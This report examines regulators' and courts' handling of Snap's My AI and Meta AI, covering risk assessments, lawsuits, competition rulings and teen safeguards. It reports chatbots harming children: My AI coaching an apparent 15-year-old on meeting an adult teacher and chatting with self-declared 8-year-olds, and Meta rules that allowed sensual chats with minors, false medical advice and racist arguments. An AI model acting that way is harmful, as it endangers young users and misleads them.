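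Snap wrote five versions of its data protection impact assessment for My AI. It dated the first 24 February 2023, three days before subscribers got the chatbot, and the second 13 April, six days before everyone else did. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, informally asked to see the assessment, Snap declined at first, calling it a "live document". The ICO formally demanded it on 19 May, the date of the third version, and Snap sent the fourth a week later. The fifth followed in November.

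In all four early versions, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and stated that the other risks would be "compounded" for this group. Each time, it recorded that a high risk remained after the protective measures and marked it as "accepted". Snap had not consulted the ICO, and the first two versions contained no measures specifically for teenagers.

In October 2023 the ICO issued a provisional notice, which sets out what a regulator intends to do and gives the company a chance to respond. It provisionally concluded that Snap had broken both duties, to assess and to consult. Among other faults, it found that Snap had not properly considered advertising to teenagers, or whether they would understand what a new kind of technology did with their data. The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until an adequate assessment was in place, so those users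 would have lost the chatbot, at least for a time.

Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings just before the launch had settled on a medium risk, and that staff had entered the wrong rating and then copied it from version to version. The ICO observed that this fitted poorly with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation. Because Snap had not actually judged the remaining risk to be high, it had not needed to consult the ICO.

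The fifth assessment, written seven months after the full release, dealt with the other complaint. In it, Snap identified seven risks to users in general, explained why it rated each one as it did, and went through all 15 standards of the ICO's code for services that children use. One risk was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, answers and entertainment, which could lead to isolation or loneliness.

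The measures for teenagers included the under-18 signal, a notice telling them to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer, and limits meant to stop My AI from doing their homework, for instance by writing essays. Through Family Centre, Snapchat's parental supervision tool, parents could see whether their child was using My AI and were later able to turn it off. Snap had also moved a warning against sharing confidential or sensitive information from the notice users see before their first conversation to a support page. It revised that notice in December 2023.

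The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 because Snap had produced a proper assessment, which is what the ICO had proposed to order. It had not proposed a fine. The ICO found that Snap had an adequate assessment as of 22 November 2023, nearly nine months after subscribers first got the chatbot. It did not examine whether Snap's use of the data was lawful more generally, and it declined to endorse several of Snap's conclusions, including the claim that people would be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. It also did not rule on whether Snap should have placed a chatbot at the top of teenagers' chats with no way to remove it, so an operator can meet the duty to assess a default thoroughly and still keep the default.

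### The US referral that went quiet

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC must refer cases when it wants civil penalties or when a company has broken an earlier settlement. The agency said it had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so, as the digital-rights group EPIC noted in *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025). The FTC did not publish the complaint or describe the harm to young users. Snap responded that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

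The FTC's three Democratic commissioners supported the referral. The agency recorded its two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent from the vote. But Ferguson, who became chair days later, issued a statement opposing the complaint, arguing that it misapplied the law and conflicted with the First Amendment.

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed a case. Later in 2025 Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner who had backed the referral, said publicly that its status was unknown, according to AllMind, a financial news site. The complaint is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence was weak, as Snap maintained, or the case lapsed because control of the agency changed. The referral is therefore poor evidence either way about what My AI did to its users.

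### Utah's allegations

Utah's consumer protection division and attorney general sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. The suit covers Snapchat as a whole, including My AI, disappearing messages, notifications, and the company's handling of drug sales and sexual exploitation. No court has ruled on whether the claims about My AI are true.

Utah's accusation most relevant to defaults is that Snap used dark patterns. The state alleges that Snap put My AI above users' real friends, enabled it for everyone and made it impossible to remove, to get children to use it and to collect what they wrote. It also alleges that Snap knew users objected and went ahead to meet its early financial goals. If documents confirm this, they would provide the evidence of intent that Beignon and colleagues' screenshots could not.

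Many of the state's quotations from Snap's internal documents became public a month after the suit began. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025) reports that, according to the state, Snap tested My AI "for an unusually short time" and some senior engineering managers called the decision to launch quickly "reckless". Employees had also warned that the chatbot made up answers and that people could trick it into saying almost anything. The state describes the paying subscribers as unknowing "guinea pigs". The state chose these extracts from the documents, and no court has tested Snap's full reply, but the criticisms in them come from Snap's own staff.

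The Tribune also reports that, by the state's count, the people in Utah who received the chatbot in the full release included 400,856 daily Snapchat users aged 13 to 24. The figure doesn't show how many of these users tried the chatbot, and most of them may have been adults.

State investigators ran their own tests of My AI, using accounts they presented as belonging to minors. On one account, the tester claimed to be 12 and then 8, both below Snapchat's minimum age, and My AI kept chatting each time. It advised an account presented as a 15-year-old girl's on how to flirt with her adult Spanish teacher, and suggested asking him to meet her outside school. It also gave accounts with stated ages of 10 and 12 detailed answers about how to conceive.

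The tests show that Snap's safeguards could still fail long after the fifth risk assessment had listed them. They do not show how often the safeguards fail, because the investigators set out to provoke failures and the state published only the results that supported its case. My AI's answer to the tester who claimed to be 8 also follows from its design. It receives an age bracket based on Snap's records, and the tester's claim in the chat evidently did not change how it treated the account.

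Utah also alleges that My AI receives users' location even when they turn on Ghost Mode, which hides it from their friends. Snap confirms on its help pages that My AI has the location of users who share it with Snapchat, even in Ghost Mode, and it told the ICO that this means the city or region, not a precise position. The dispute is mostly about whether users could be expected to know this. Utah similarly alleges that Snap disclosed OpenAI's role only on a support page that few users would find.

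The Utah Attorney General's Office's *Motion to Dismiss Under Rule 12(b)(1) and 12(b)(6)* (2025) summarises a formal notice that the attorney general sent Snap under the state's privacy law before suing. In it, the attorney general accused Snap of, among other things, collecting sensitive data through My AI without telling people and giving them a chance to opt out. The law lets companies collect such data by default, provided users can stop it, so the charge does not depend on whether a chatbot should be opt-in for teenagers.

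Snap answered the suit mainly on constitutional grounds. A court had already blocked a 2024 Utah law on age checks for social media because it probably violated free speech, and Snap accused the state of trying to impose the same restrictions through the lawsuit. *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (News From The States, 2025) reports that Snap said it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and continued to monitor the chatbot. That response would address the claims about the launch better than it would address the state's own tests, which took place later.

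### Turning it off, and the cases in 2026

The options for removing My AI have changed over time. Snap stated in its November 2023 risk assessment that only subscribers could remove it from the top of the chat feed. By June 2025, according to Utah, users could unpin it or clear the conversation, but it remained in the app and prominent in the Chat section. Deseret News (2025), a Utah newspaper, reported that month that only paying subscribers could remove it. The accounts differ on what subscribers can do, perhaps because some writers mean removing My AI from the feed and others mean removing it from Snapchat altogether. If subscribers could remove it, Snap was charging for a stronger option than unpinning, whereas in March 2023 people paid to have My AI.

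Children got My AI before their parents got their own control over it. Utah alleges that Snap withheld an option from parents for the first eight months. This appears to be the off switch, because Snap told the ICO in February 2024 that parents could now turn My AI on and off for their teenager through Family Centre. My AI is still on by default, and it stays on unless a parent has linked accounts with the child, knows about the setting and uses it.

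Snap had tried to keep the dispute with Utah out of the state's courts. On 19 June 2025, two days before its deadline to fix the alleged privacy violations, it filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) in federal court, seeking to stop Utah from suing or opening new investigations over several subjects, including My AI. The judge dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 without deciding the dispute over My AI, because hearing it could interfere with the state's own suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Utah's suit continues in state court, with no reported ruling on the chatbot as of early December 2026.

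West Virginia filed a similar consumer protection suit on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the state accuses Snap of rushing My AI to minors without adequate testing, and relies on the Washington Post's 2023 tests. The state also repeats the Ghost Mode claim in the present tense, so it evidently believes My AI is still open to children and receiving their location. The descriptions of the removal options date from mid-2025, and Snap has changed those options before.

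## Meta AI in WhatsApp and the competition cases

The cases against Snap concerned data, children and consumer protection. When Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, authorities in Italy, Brazil and Brussels responded with competition law, which stops powerful companies from shutting out their rivals. They asked whether Meta had favoured its own chatbot over its rivals' by putting it in a messaging app that almost everyone has. Italy's authority treated building Meta AI in by default as a possible offence in its own right.

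### How Meta AI reached the apps

Meta began adding Meta AI to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries in March 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reported in the July decision that opened its case that the circular Meta AI icon appeared on the main screen for a growing number of users, and that the search bar suggested questions to try. Meta had also preinstalled the assistant in Messenger, and Instagram users could ask it questions through that app's messaging service.

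In Italy, Meta built Meta AI into its apps before offering it on a separate website, so almost all the Italians who wrote to it in its first weeks had found it inside an app they already used. OpenAI, by contrast, launched ChatGPT as a separate service in 2022, and people who later wanted it on WhatsApp had to add it as a contact.

By November 2025 Meta had extended the assistant to other parts of the app, adding an "Ask" button at the right of the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option in the forwarding menu. A user about to forward a friend's message could send it to the assistant instead. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) recorded both changes when it widened its case that month. *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Meta introduced a business agent in June 2026 that lets companies on WhatsApp use AI agents too.

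Like the people who complained to the BBC, users in the EU had little control over the assistant's position. The Italian authority found that they could not remove the icon or the search function. They could start a chat with ChatGPT, but Meta AI stayed on the main screen.

The authority also struggled to work out what Meta did with the conversations. In a notice in the first chat with Meta AI, Meta said it did not use them to improve its AI. But its policy pages led to a form for objecting to that use, and it said in its privacy centre that it did train on people's interactions with AI. The authority tentatively understood that Meta trained on questions to the assistant unless the user objected, and on private messages only if someone in the chat shared them with the AI. If so, training was on by default, and the form for objecting was several pages away from the chat.

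The authority put the number of people using Meta's messaging apps at about 2 billion worldwide, more than 120 million in Europe and about 37 million in Italy. It argued that the preset had turned them into potential users of Meta AI almost at once, but the figures do not show how many of them ever wrote to the assistant.

The figures are also rough. The Italian figure of 37 million comes from a forecast published in 2021. The authority also cited a report that about 90% of Italians use WhatsApp each month, but 90% of Italy's roughly 59 million people would be about 53 million, so the percentage probably refers to a narrower group, such as adults who are online. The authority gave no breakdown by age.

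### Italy's case against the preset

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal, but a dominant company may not use its strength in one market to distort competition in another. The Italian authority suspected Meta of tying, which means supplying a product people want together with one they did not ask for.

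Tying requires two separate products, so selling a car with its wheels does not count. The authority argued that people use WhatsApp to reach one another and Meta AI to get answers, and that the technologies differ as well. WhatsApp has to carry encrypted messages quickly between millions of people, while Meta AI generates text with a language model. WhatsApp's comparison of the assistant with Channels and Status implies that Meta AI is one more feature of the app. The case depends heavily on this point, because if the assistant is a feature, Meta has only improved its own product.

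The authority also had to show that Meta was dominant in messaging. It cited the 90% figure for WhatsApp, against 47.7% for Messenger, which Meta also owns, and 47.2% for Telegram, the largest competitor. It put Meta's market share well above half. The authority followed European Commission guidance that a free product such as WhatsApp can have a market, which regulators define by what the product does and how hard it is to switch.

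The Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced the case on 30 July 2025, the day after officials inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary. It argued that Meta could harm competition by "imposing" the assistant on its customers, steering them into the new market for chatbots rather than winning them on merit. It also argued that users might become "locked in", because the assistant's answers would become more useful as it learned about them. Meta had already begun to let Meta AI remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger.

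The authority cited good precedents for the argument: the 2007 judgment against Microsoft, which had built its media player into Windows, and the Commission's 2024 decision on Facebook and Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a post on the legal publisher's competition blog, describes the integration as "a fairly clear cut abuse of dominance case". But its author had repeatedly called for faster action against Meta, and the authority had so far said only that it suspected abuse.

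The weakest part of the authority's case was the claim that people would come to depend on the preset assistant. Its own figures imply that more than a third of Italians use both WhatsApp and Messenger, so many people are willing to keep more than one free app for the same job, and they might do the same with chatbots. But people often keep a second messaging app because some of their friends use it, and that reason doesn't apply to chatbots.

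### The ban on rival assistants

Meta then gave the authorities a simpler case by changing the terms of the WhatsApp Business API. Companies use this interface to connect their systems to WhatsApp, for example to send order notifications or answer customers, and some AI companies had used it to offer their assistants as contacts that people could message. On 15 October 2025 Meta forbade this wherever AI was the main service on offer, and gave itself discretion to decide when that was so. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the API.

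The ban took effect immediately for new companies and on 15 January 2026 for those already on WhatsApp, including OpenAI, Microsoft with its Copilot assistant, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool. Two smaller companies had more to lose. The Spanish assistant Luzia had been on WhatsApp since April 2023 and did not have its own app until 2024. Poke, made by a Californian start-up, works inside messaging apps and uses people's email and calendars to do tasks such as rescheduling meetings. Once the ban took full effect, Meta AI was both the preset assistant on WhatsApp and the only general-purpose one.

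On 25 November 2025 the Italian authority added the ban to its case as a refusal of access. EU courts had traditionally required proof in such cases that the rival could not do business without the dominant company's facility. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. It ruled that where a company has built a platform for others to use, shutting a competitor out can be an abuse even if the competitor could survive without the platform. Meta had built the WhatsApp interface for other businesses and had let AI companies use it, so the precedent fitted well.

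The authority also proposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. One would suspend the new terms. Another would stop Meta from changing Meta AI's accessibility, visibility or functions in ways that increased its presence in WhatsApp at competitors' expense. That measure would have left the existing icon in place, but it would have been the only one in any of these cases to limit the preset directly.

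The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), which announced the order on 24 December, covers only the suspension of WhatsApp's terms barring rival AI chatbots. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also ordered Meta to suspend the terms. Rogers and Fila observe in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* that by then the European Commission was lagging behind several national authorities, in the EU and elsewhere, in using such orders.

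### The European Commission's order

The Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own investigation into the ban in December 2025. The investigation covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national authority continued its case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures.

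On 4 March Meta readmitted competing assistants but charged them a fee. In April the Commission said that the fee seemed to exclude them just as the ban had, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

Interim measures do not require a finding that a company has broken the law. As the Commission explains in European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it needs to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Its reasoning had four steps:

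1. Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
2. By banning other general-purpose assistants, Meta appeared to have refused access to an infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them.
3. The fee appeared to have the same practical effect as the ban.
4. The market for assistants was growing fast and small companies could still challenge large ones, so exclusion at this stage could do damage that a later ruling could not repair.

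The Commission had used this tool only once before under its current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. It could instead have used the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets standing obligations for the largest platforms. *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the Commission may have chosen its antitrust powers because the case seemed serious and urgent.

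### Meta's arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

The claim that rivals do not need WhatsApp is strongest for OpenAI, because ChatGPT became the most widely used chatbot through its own website and app and could survive losing its WhatsApp contact. The claim is weaker for Poke, which is designed to work inside messaging apps, and for any start-up that has no audience yet. The Android Auto judgment also made the claim less useful as a defence, because a competitor no longer has to prove that it cannot exist without the platform. The Commission regards WhatsApp as a key entry point to European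 consumers, and the Italian authority pointed out that the ban cut companies off from more than half of Italy's population while the market was taking shape.

Meta had made the technical argument publicly in December 2025, when a spokesperson told Reuters that chatbots had placed a load on WhatsApp that it was not built to carry. People may well message a chatbot far more often than a shop. But Meta had ways to deal with the strain without a ban. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) recorded in its interim decision that OpenAI had offered to contribute to infrastructure costs and that Luzia's owner had asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message, but neither succeeded.

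The terms also excluded companies based on what they offered and set no limit on the number of messages, which is an odd way to reduce traffic. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, added in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order required no new engineering because Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. This does not quite answer Meta's point, because a system that coped with chatbots in 2025 might not cope with many more of them later.

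Ribera said the fee was too high to be "economically sustainable" for competitors but gave no further details at the time, according to the Associated Press report *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). A free assistant earns little from each conversation, so even a small charge per message could make it unprofitable. Meta AI competes for the same users without having to buy access from another company.

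Meta said it would appeal, and objected that the Commission had let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta is right that OpenAI and other large companies benefit. OpenAI took part in the Italian proceedings, and Ribera said half the complainants in the Commission's case were American AI companies. But smaller assistants get the same access, and The Irish Times quoted Poke's maker as "very happy" with the decision.

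Meta itself set the free terms, which were in force until October 2025. They cover what WhatsApp calls service messages, replies to people who have written first. Meta's objection is stronger against the price than against access itself, since the Commission could in principle have allowed a modest fee. The Commission chose to restore the earlier terms because interim measures are meant to keep a market as it was until the investigation ends.

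The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover, which would be about €15 billion based on its 2024 turnover of €152 billion. The deadline for compliance passed in mid-June. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a law firm's briefing written afterwards, reports no public confirmation of whether Meta had restored access.

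### What the authorities wrote about inertia

In its November 2025 decision, the Italian authority predicted that WhatsApp users with only one assistant available would get used to it and resist switching to another. It attributed this to consumers' natural tendency to stick with their choices, which it called "status quo bias", and argued that a chatbot strengthens the bias by giving increasingly personal answers. It expected the effect to grow over time, so that an order at the end of the investigation would come too late to undo it.

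This resembles the reference-point explanation of defaults, because a user has more to lose by switching if the assistant remembers their earlier questions. The prediction is also consistent with the search-engine experiment, in which some people came to prefer Bing after using it for two weeks. But the authority cited no study of chatbot users and was concerned with competitors' ability to win customers. Users who are slow to switch assistants don't necessarily rely on them, since they may write to one only occasionally.

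The authority mentioned a second advantage that grows with use. Meta AI would be the only assistant able to learn from conversations on WhatsApp, at a time when the authority considered such training opportunities practically unrepeatable. Each person who used the assistant because it was preset would help improve it, which would attract more users. The preset clearly benefits Meta in this way, although the size of the benefit depends on how many people write to the assistant and how useful their messages are for training.

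The Commission's June announcement contains no similar argument about defaults. Ribera spoke of preserving people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them", but she was objecting to the exclusion of competitors. The order does not restrict Meta's choice of default assistant.

### What access for rivals leaves in place

Restoring access removes one of the two advantages Meta AI had in early 2026. It is no longer supposed to be the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, but it is still the only one built in. Anyone who wants ChatGPT there has to know it is available, add it as a contact and start a chat. Meta AI is already on the main screen and in the search bar, and the Italian authority noted that competitors had no way to appear in the toolbar.

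The remedy therefore helps people who already want a different assistant, but does much less about those who use Meta AI only because it is built into WhatsApp. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people use Meta AI on WhatsApp, 60 of them only because it was there. A competitor that users have to look for might attract some of the other 40, but few of the 60 are likely to look for it, and nothing in the order reduces their number. The search-engine experiment gives some support to this reasoning, because few people moved away from Google even when they were asked directly which engine they wanted.

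The tying claim could lead to a different remedy. In the Microsoft case, the Commission required the company to offer a version of Windows without its media player, so if Meta were found to have illegally tied its assistant to WhatsApp, it could be ordered to offer WhatsApp without the assistant. Another possible remedy is an off switch. No authority has yet secured either option for users, though few might use one that Meta did not set as the default.

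It is unclear whether the tying claim is still being investigated. The Italian authority closed its investigation on 8 June 2026, the day before the Commission's order, on the grounds that the Commission had extended its own investigation into the same issue to Italy (Armellini, 2026). But the Commission has described its investigation as covering Meta's policy on other companies' access to WhatsApp, whereas the Italian case began with Meta's preinstallation of its own assistant. The Commission says that its inquiry into "all parts of the case" continues, which could include preinstallation, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

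The legal questions in these cases are whether Meta is dominant and whether its conduct shuts out competitors, and neither depends on the user's age. The authorities therefore had no reason to ask whether a default setting suitable for adults was suitable for children, or how the assistant answered children. Meta's rules for chatbots that talk with teenagers became the subject of separate disputes.

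The interests of competitors and young users can differ. An order that made Meta AI opt-in would help both the companies that want WhatsApp users to consider other assistants and the parents who want their child to use none. An order that opens the app to more assistants helps the companies, but it can also increase the number of chatbots a teenager can message there. Luzia, for example, offers conversation and help with studying, which could both appeal to teenagers. Each company may set its own age limits and safeguards, so a parent who has worked out how to deal with Meta AI would have to do the same for the next assistant.

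## Meta's chatbots and teenagers: internal rules, withdrawal and parental controls

The competition authorities had no reason to ask how Meta AI answers children, but journalists, campaigners and US state attorneys general did. They were concerned with two kinds of chatbot. Meta AI is the general assistant that answers questions in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. AI characters are chatbots with personas, which people find or create through Meta's AI Studio.

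Teenagers could use both the Meta AI assistant and AI characters by default until early 2026, when Meta withdrew the characters from users under 18 but kept the assistant. Meta AI is in the apps from the start, whereas teenagers had to choose a character to talk to, although the apps contained links to AI Studio.

Meta uses the birthday on an account and age-estimation software to decide which users to treat as teenagers. It automatically gives these users Teen Accounts, a set of restrictions it introduced in 2024.

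### What the internal rules allowed

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed a 200-page internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the answers staff should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules covered Meta's general assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

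One section, on users who describe themselves as children, allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and comment on the child's attractiveness. Other passages let chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Answers that Meta's rules called "acceptable" were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. But people who train a model have little reason to correct an answer that the rules accept, so a flirtatious reply to a self-declared 13-year-old would presumably have gone uncorrected. The document is strong evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but it does not show how often the chatbots gave real children such replies.

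Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, wrote that the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after he asked about them. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, a Meta representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the approval of the rules by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist. Someone who approves 200 pages may not have read every example, but several departments would all have had to miss these. The representative also referred to Meta's policies for AI characters, although the rules covered the assistant too.

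Senator Edward Markey first wrote to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023. In a later letter, he argued that Meta revised the rules only when Reuters made them public. Reuters reported that Meta changed them slightly earlier, after receiving the news agency's questions. In both accounts, outside scrutiny prompted the change.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling content itself is different from letting a user post it. Meta arguably bears even more responsibility for a built-in assistant, because it writes the rules for the answers and puts the assistant in every account.

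### Tests on teenage accounts

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families and campaigns on children's safety online, tested Meta AI in 2025. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, told a US Senate committee that September that the organisation had worked with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, and set up accounts modelled on teenagers (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). The testers tested leading chatbots on self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises.

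Common Sense Media tested Meta AI in Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and Meta's own AI service, and found similar failures throughout. It reported that Meta AI's system for detecting self-harm failed even when testers on teenage accounts said outright that they were harming themselves. Meta AI also helped plan dangerous activities. Common Sense Media described a pattern of the chatbot engaging with harmful behaviour but rejecting healthy requests for help. Its founder, James Steyer, concluded that Meta needed to rebuild the system completely.

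Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers in both "assistant" and "companion" mode. If that is right, removing the characters deals with only part of the problem, because the general assistant was also unsafe. The organisation's *Youth AI Safety Institute* also rates two chatbots outside social apps, ChatGPT 5 and the teenage version of Google's Gemini, as "high" risk, one level better than Meta AI.

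Like Utah's tests of My AI, Common Sense Media's tests cannot show how often the assistant would fail a teenager asking ordinary questions, although Common Sense Media was not trying to win a lawsuit. The testers found the same failures in several apps, so these were probably not just a few odd answers. The results describe Meta AI in 2025, before most of the later changes.

### Retraining, then withdrawal

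Meta announced in 2025 that it was changing how its chatbots respond to teenagers. That October, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), by Instagram's head and Meta's chief AI officer, described the restrictions then in place. Meta had designed its AI characters to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct teenagers to expert help where appropriate. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

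That week Meta also set a general standard that its AI products, including the assistant, should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for viewers aged 13 and over. Fortune (2025) reported the new standard for Teen Accounts as "PG-13", the US film rating. Meta later changed its wording after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which issues the ratings, and now says that the association does not rate or endorse its settings.

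A film rating is an awkward model for a chatbot because a film is the same for every viewer, whereas a chatbot responds to what each teenager writes. The standard can rule out explicit language, but it gives little guidance on how to answer a teenager who admits to self-harm, a situation in which Common Sense Media had found some of the worst failures.

Mosseri and Wang promised new parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their children discussed with the characters and the assistant. The assistant itself would remain available whatever the parents chose.

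Meta then withdrew the characters from teenagers before delivering the parental controls. On 23 January 2026 it announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access in the coming weeks, as would people who claimed to be adults but whom its software identified as probable teenagers.

The withdrawal reached far more teenagers than the promised switch could have, because it did not require parents to act. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use AI characters, 200 of them have a parent who supervises their account, and 50 of those parents turn the characters off. The switch would protect 50 teenagers, while the withdrawal would cover all 1,000 except those whom Meta mistakes for adults.

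Meta explained the pause by saying that it was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. The company was also due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harms to children (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Character.AI, which specialises in chatbot personas, had announced a ban on teenagers the previous autumn.

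Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports that the FTC and the Texas attorney general were investigating Meta and other companies. New Mexico's attorney general was about to take Meta to trial over child safety, and Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about its chatbots. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that litigation influenced Meta's decision to pause teens' access. New Mexico won its trial later in 2026, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Chatbots were only one issue in that dispute, so the victory does not settle whether Meta should let parents turn the assistant off.

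Meta described the withdrawal as temporary. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reported that the company planned a version for teenagers limited to education, sport and hobbies. Mosseri and Wang had named the same subjects for the existing characters three months earlier, so the main difference might be the parental controls. Later in 2026, Meta still said on a help page that users under 18 could chat only with Meta AI and that it had removed their links to AI Studio. As of early October, the characters did not appear to have returned for teenagers.

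### The controls of 2026

Most of Meta's newer controls depend on parental supervision, which links a parent's account to a teenager's. Supervision starts when the parent sends the teenager an invitation, according to Meta's Family Center site. Without one, the teenager has only the protections that Meta applies to every Teen Account.

The main automatic protection is the 13+ setting. Under it, Meta trains the assistant to decline sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers, refuse them recipes for alcoholic drinks, and steer them towards safer subjects. Parents can choose a stricter setting called Limited Content, which Meta extended to the assistant in July 2026. The assistant then refuses a wider range of requests but stays in the app.

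#### Topics without transcripts

In April 2026, Meta began to show supervising parents what their children ask the assistant about. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a new tab in the supervision tools for Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. It works in three steps:

1. The teenager writes to Meta AI, and Meta sorts the questions into broad topics such as School, Entertainment or Relationships. It includes questions that the assistant declined to answer.
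2. The parent opens the supervision page and sees up to ten topics from the past seven days.
3. The teenager can see the same list. The parent cannot read the questions or the replies.

In the examples on Meta's help page, a question about photosynthesis appears as Academics, and a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as Relationships.

The topics protect teenagers' privacy, but they can hide what a parent would want to know. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. When a teenager asks about one of these, Meta displays the topic with all its subtopics, so a question about sore muscles could look the same as one about drugs. Relationships includes "interactions with AI", so a teenager who is becoming attached to a chatbot could look the same as one who has argued with a sister. Very short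 messages may produce no topic at all.

Another reason parents can learn little about reliance from the tab is that a single question and an hour of messages every night can add the same topic to its list of what a teenager asked about. Parents can see how long their child spends in an app, but that total combines the assistant with everything else.

#### Alerts about self-harm

In July 2026, Meta announced that it would alert supervising parents if a teenager's conversation with the assistant suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm (Meta, 2026). The alerts started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta was already alerting parents whose children repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time.

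A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a person reviews each one it flags. If the teenager's intention is ambiguous, Meta errs on the side of sending the alert, which includes expert advice on how to talk about the subject.

Human review matters because most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. In a hypothetical example where 500 of 100,000 conversations suggest a real risk, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 450 conversations correctly and 995 by mistake. Without reviewers, more than two-thirds of Meta's warnings to families would be false alarms. Meta has not published the actual error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases the system misses.

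Parents have to turn on supervision to get the alerts, which Meta then sends automatically (Lovejoy, 2026, *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm*). A teenager without a supervising parent can still get a helpline number and a suggestion to speak to a trusted adult, but Meta does not tell anyone at home.

Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when a user of any age appears to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025. This would not depend on parental supervision, so it could reach teenagers whose parents have never opened the settings.

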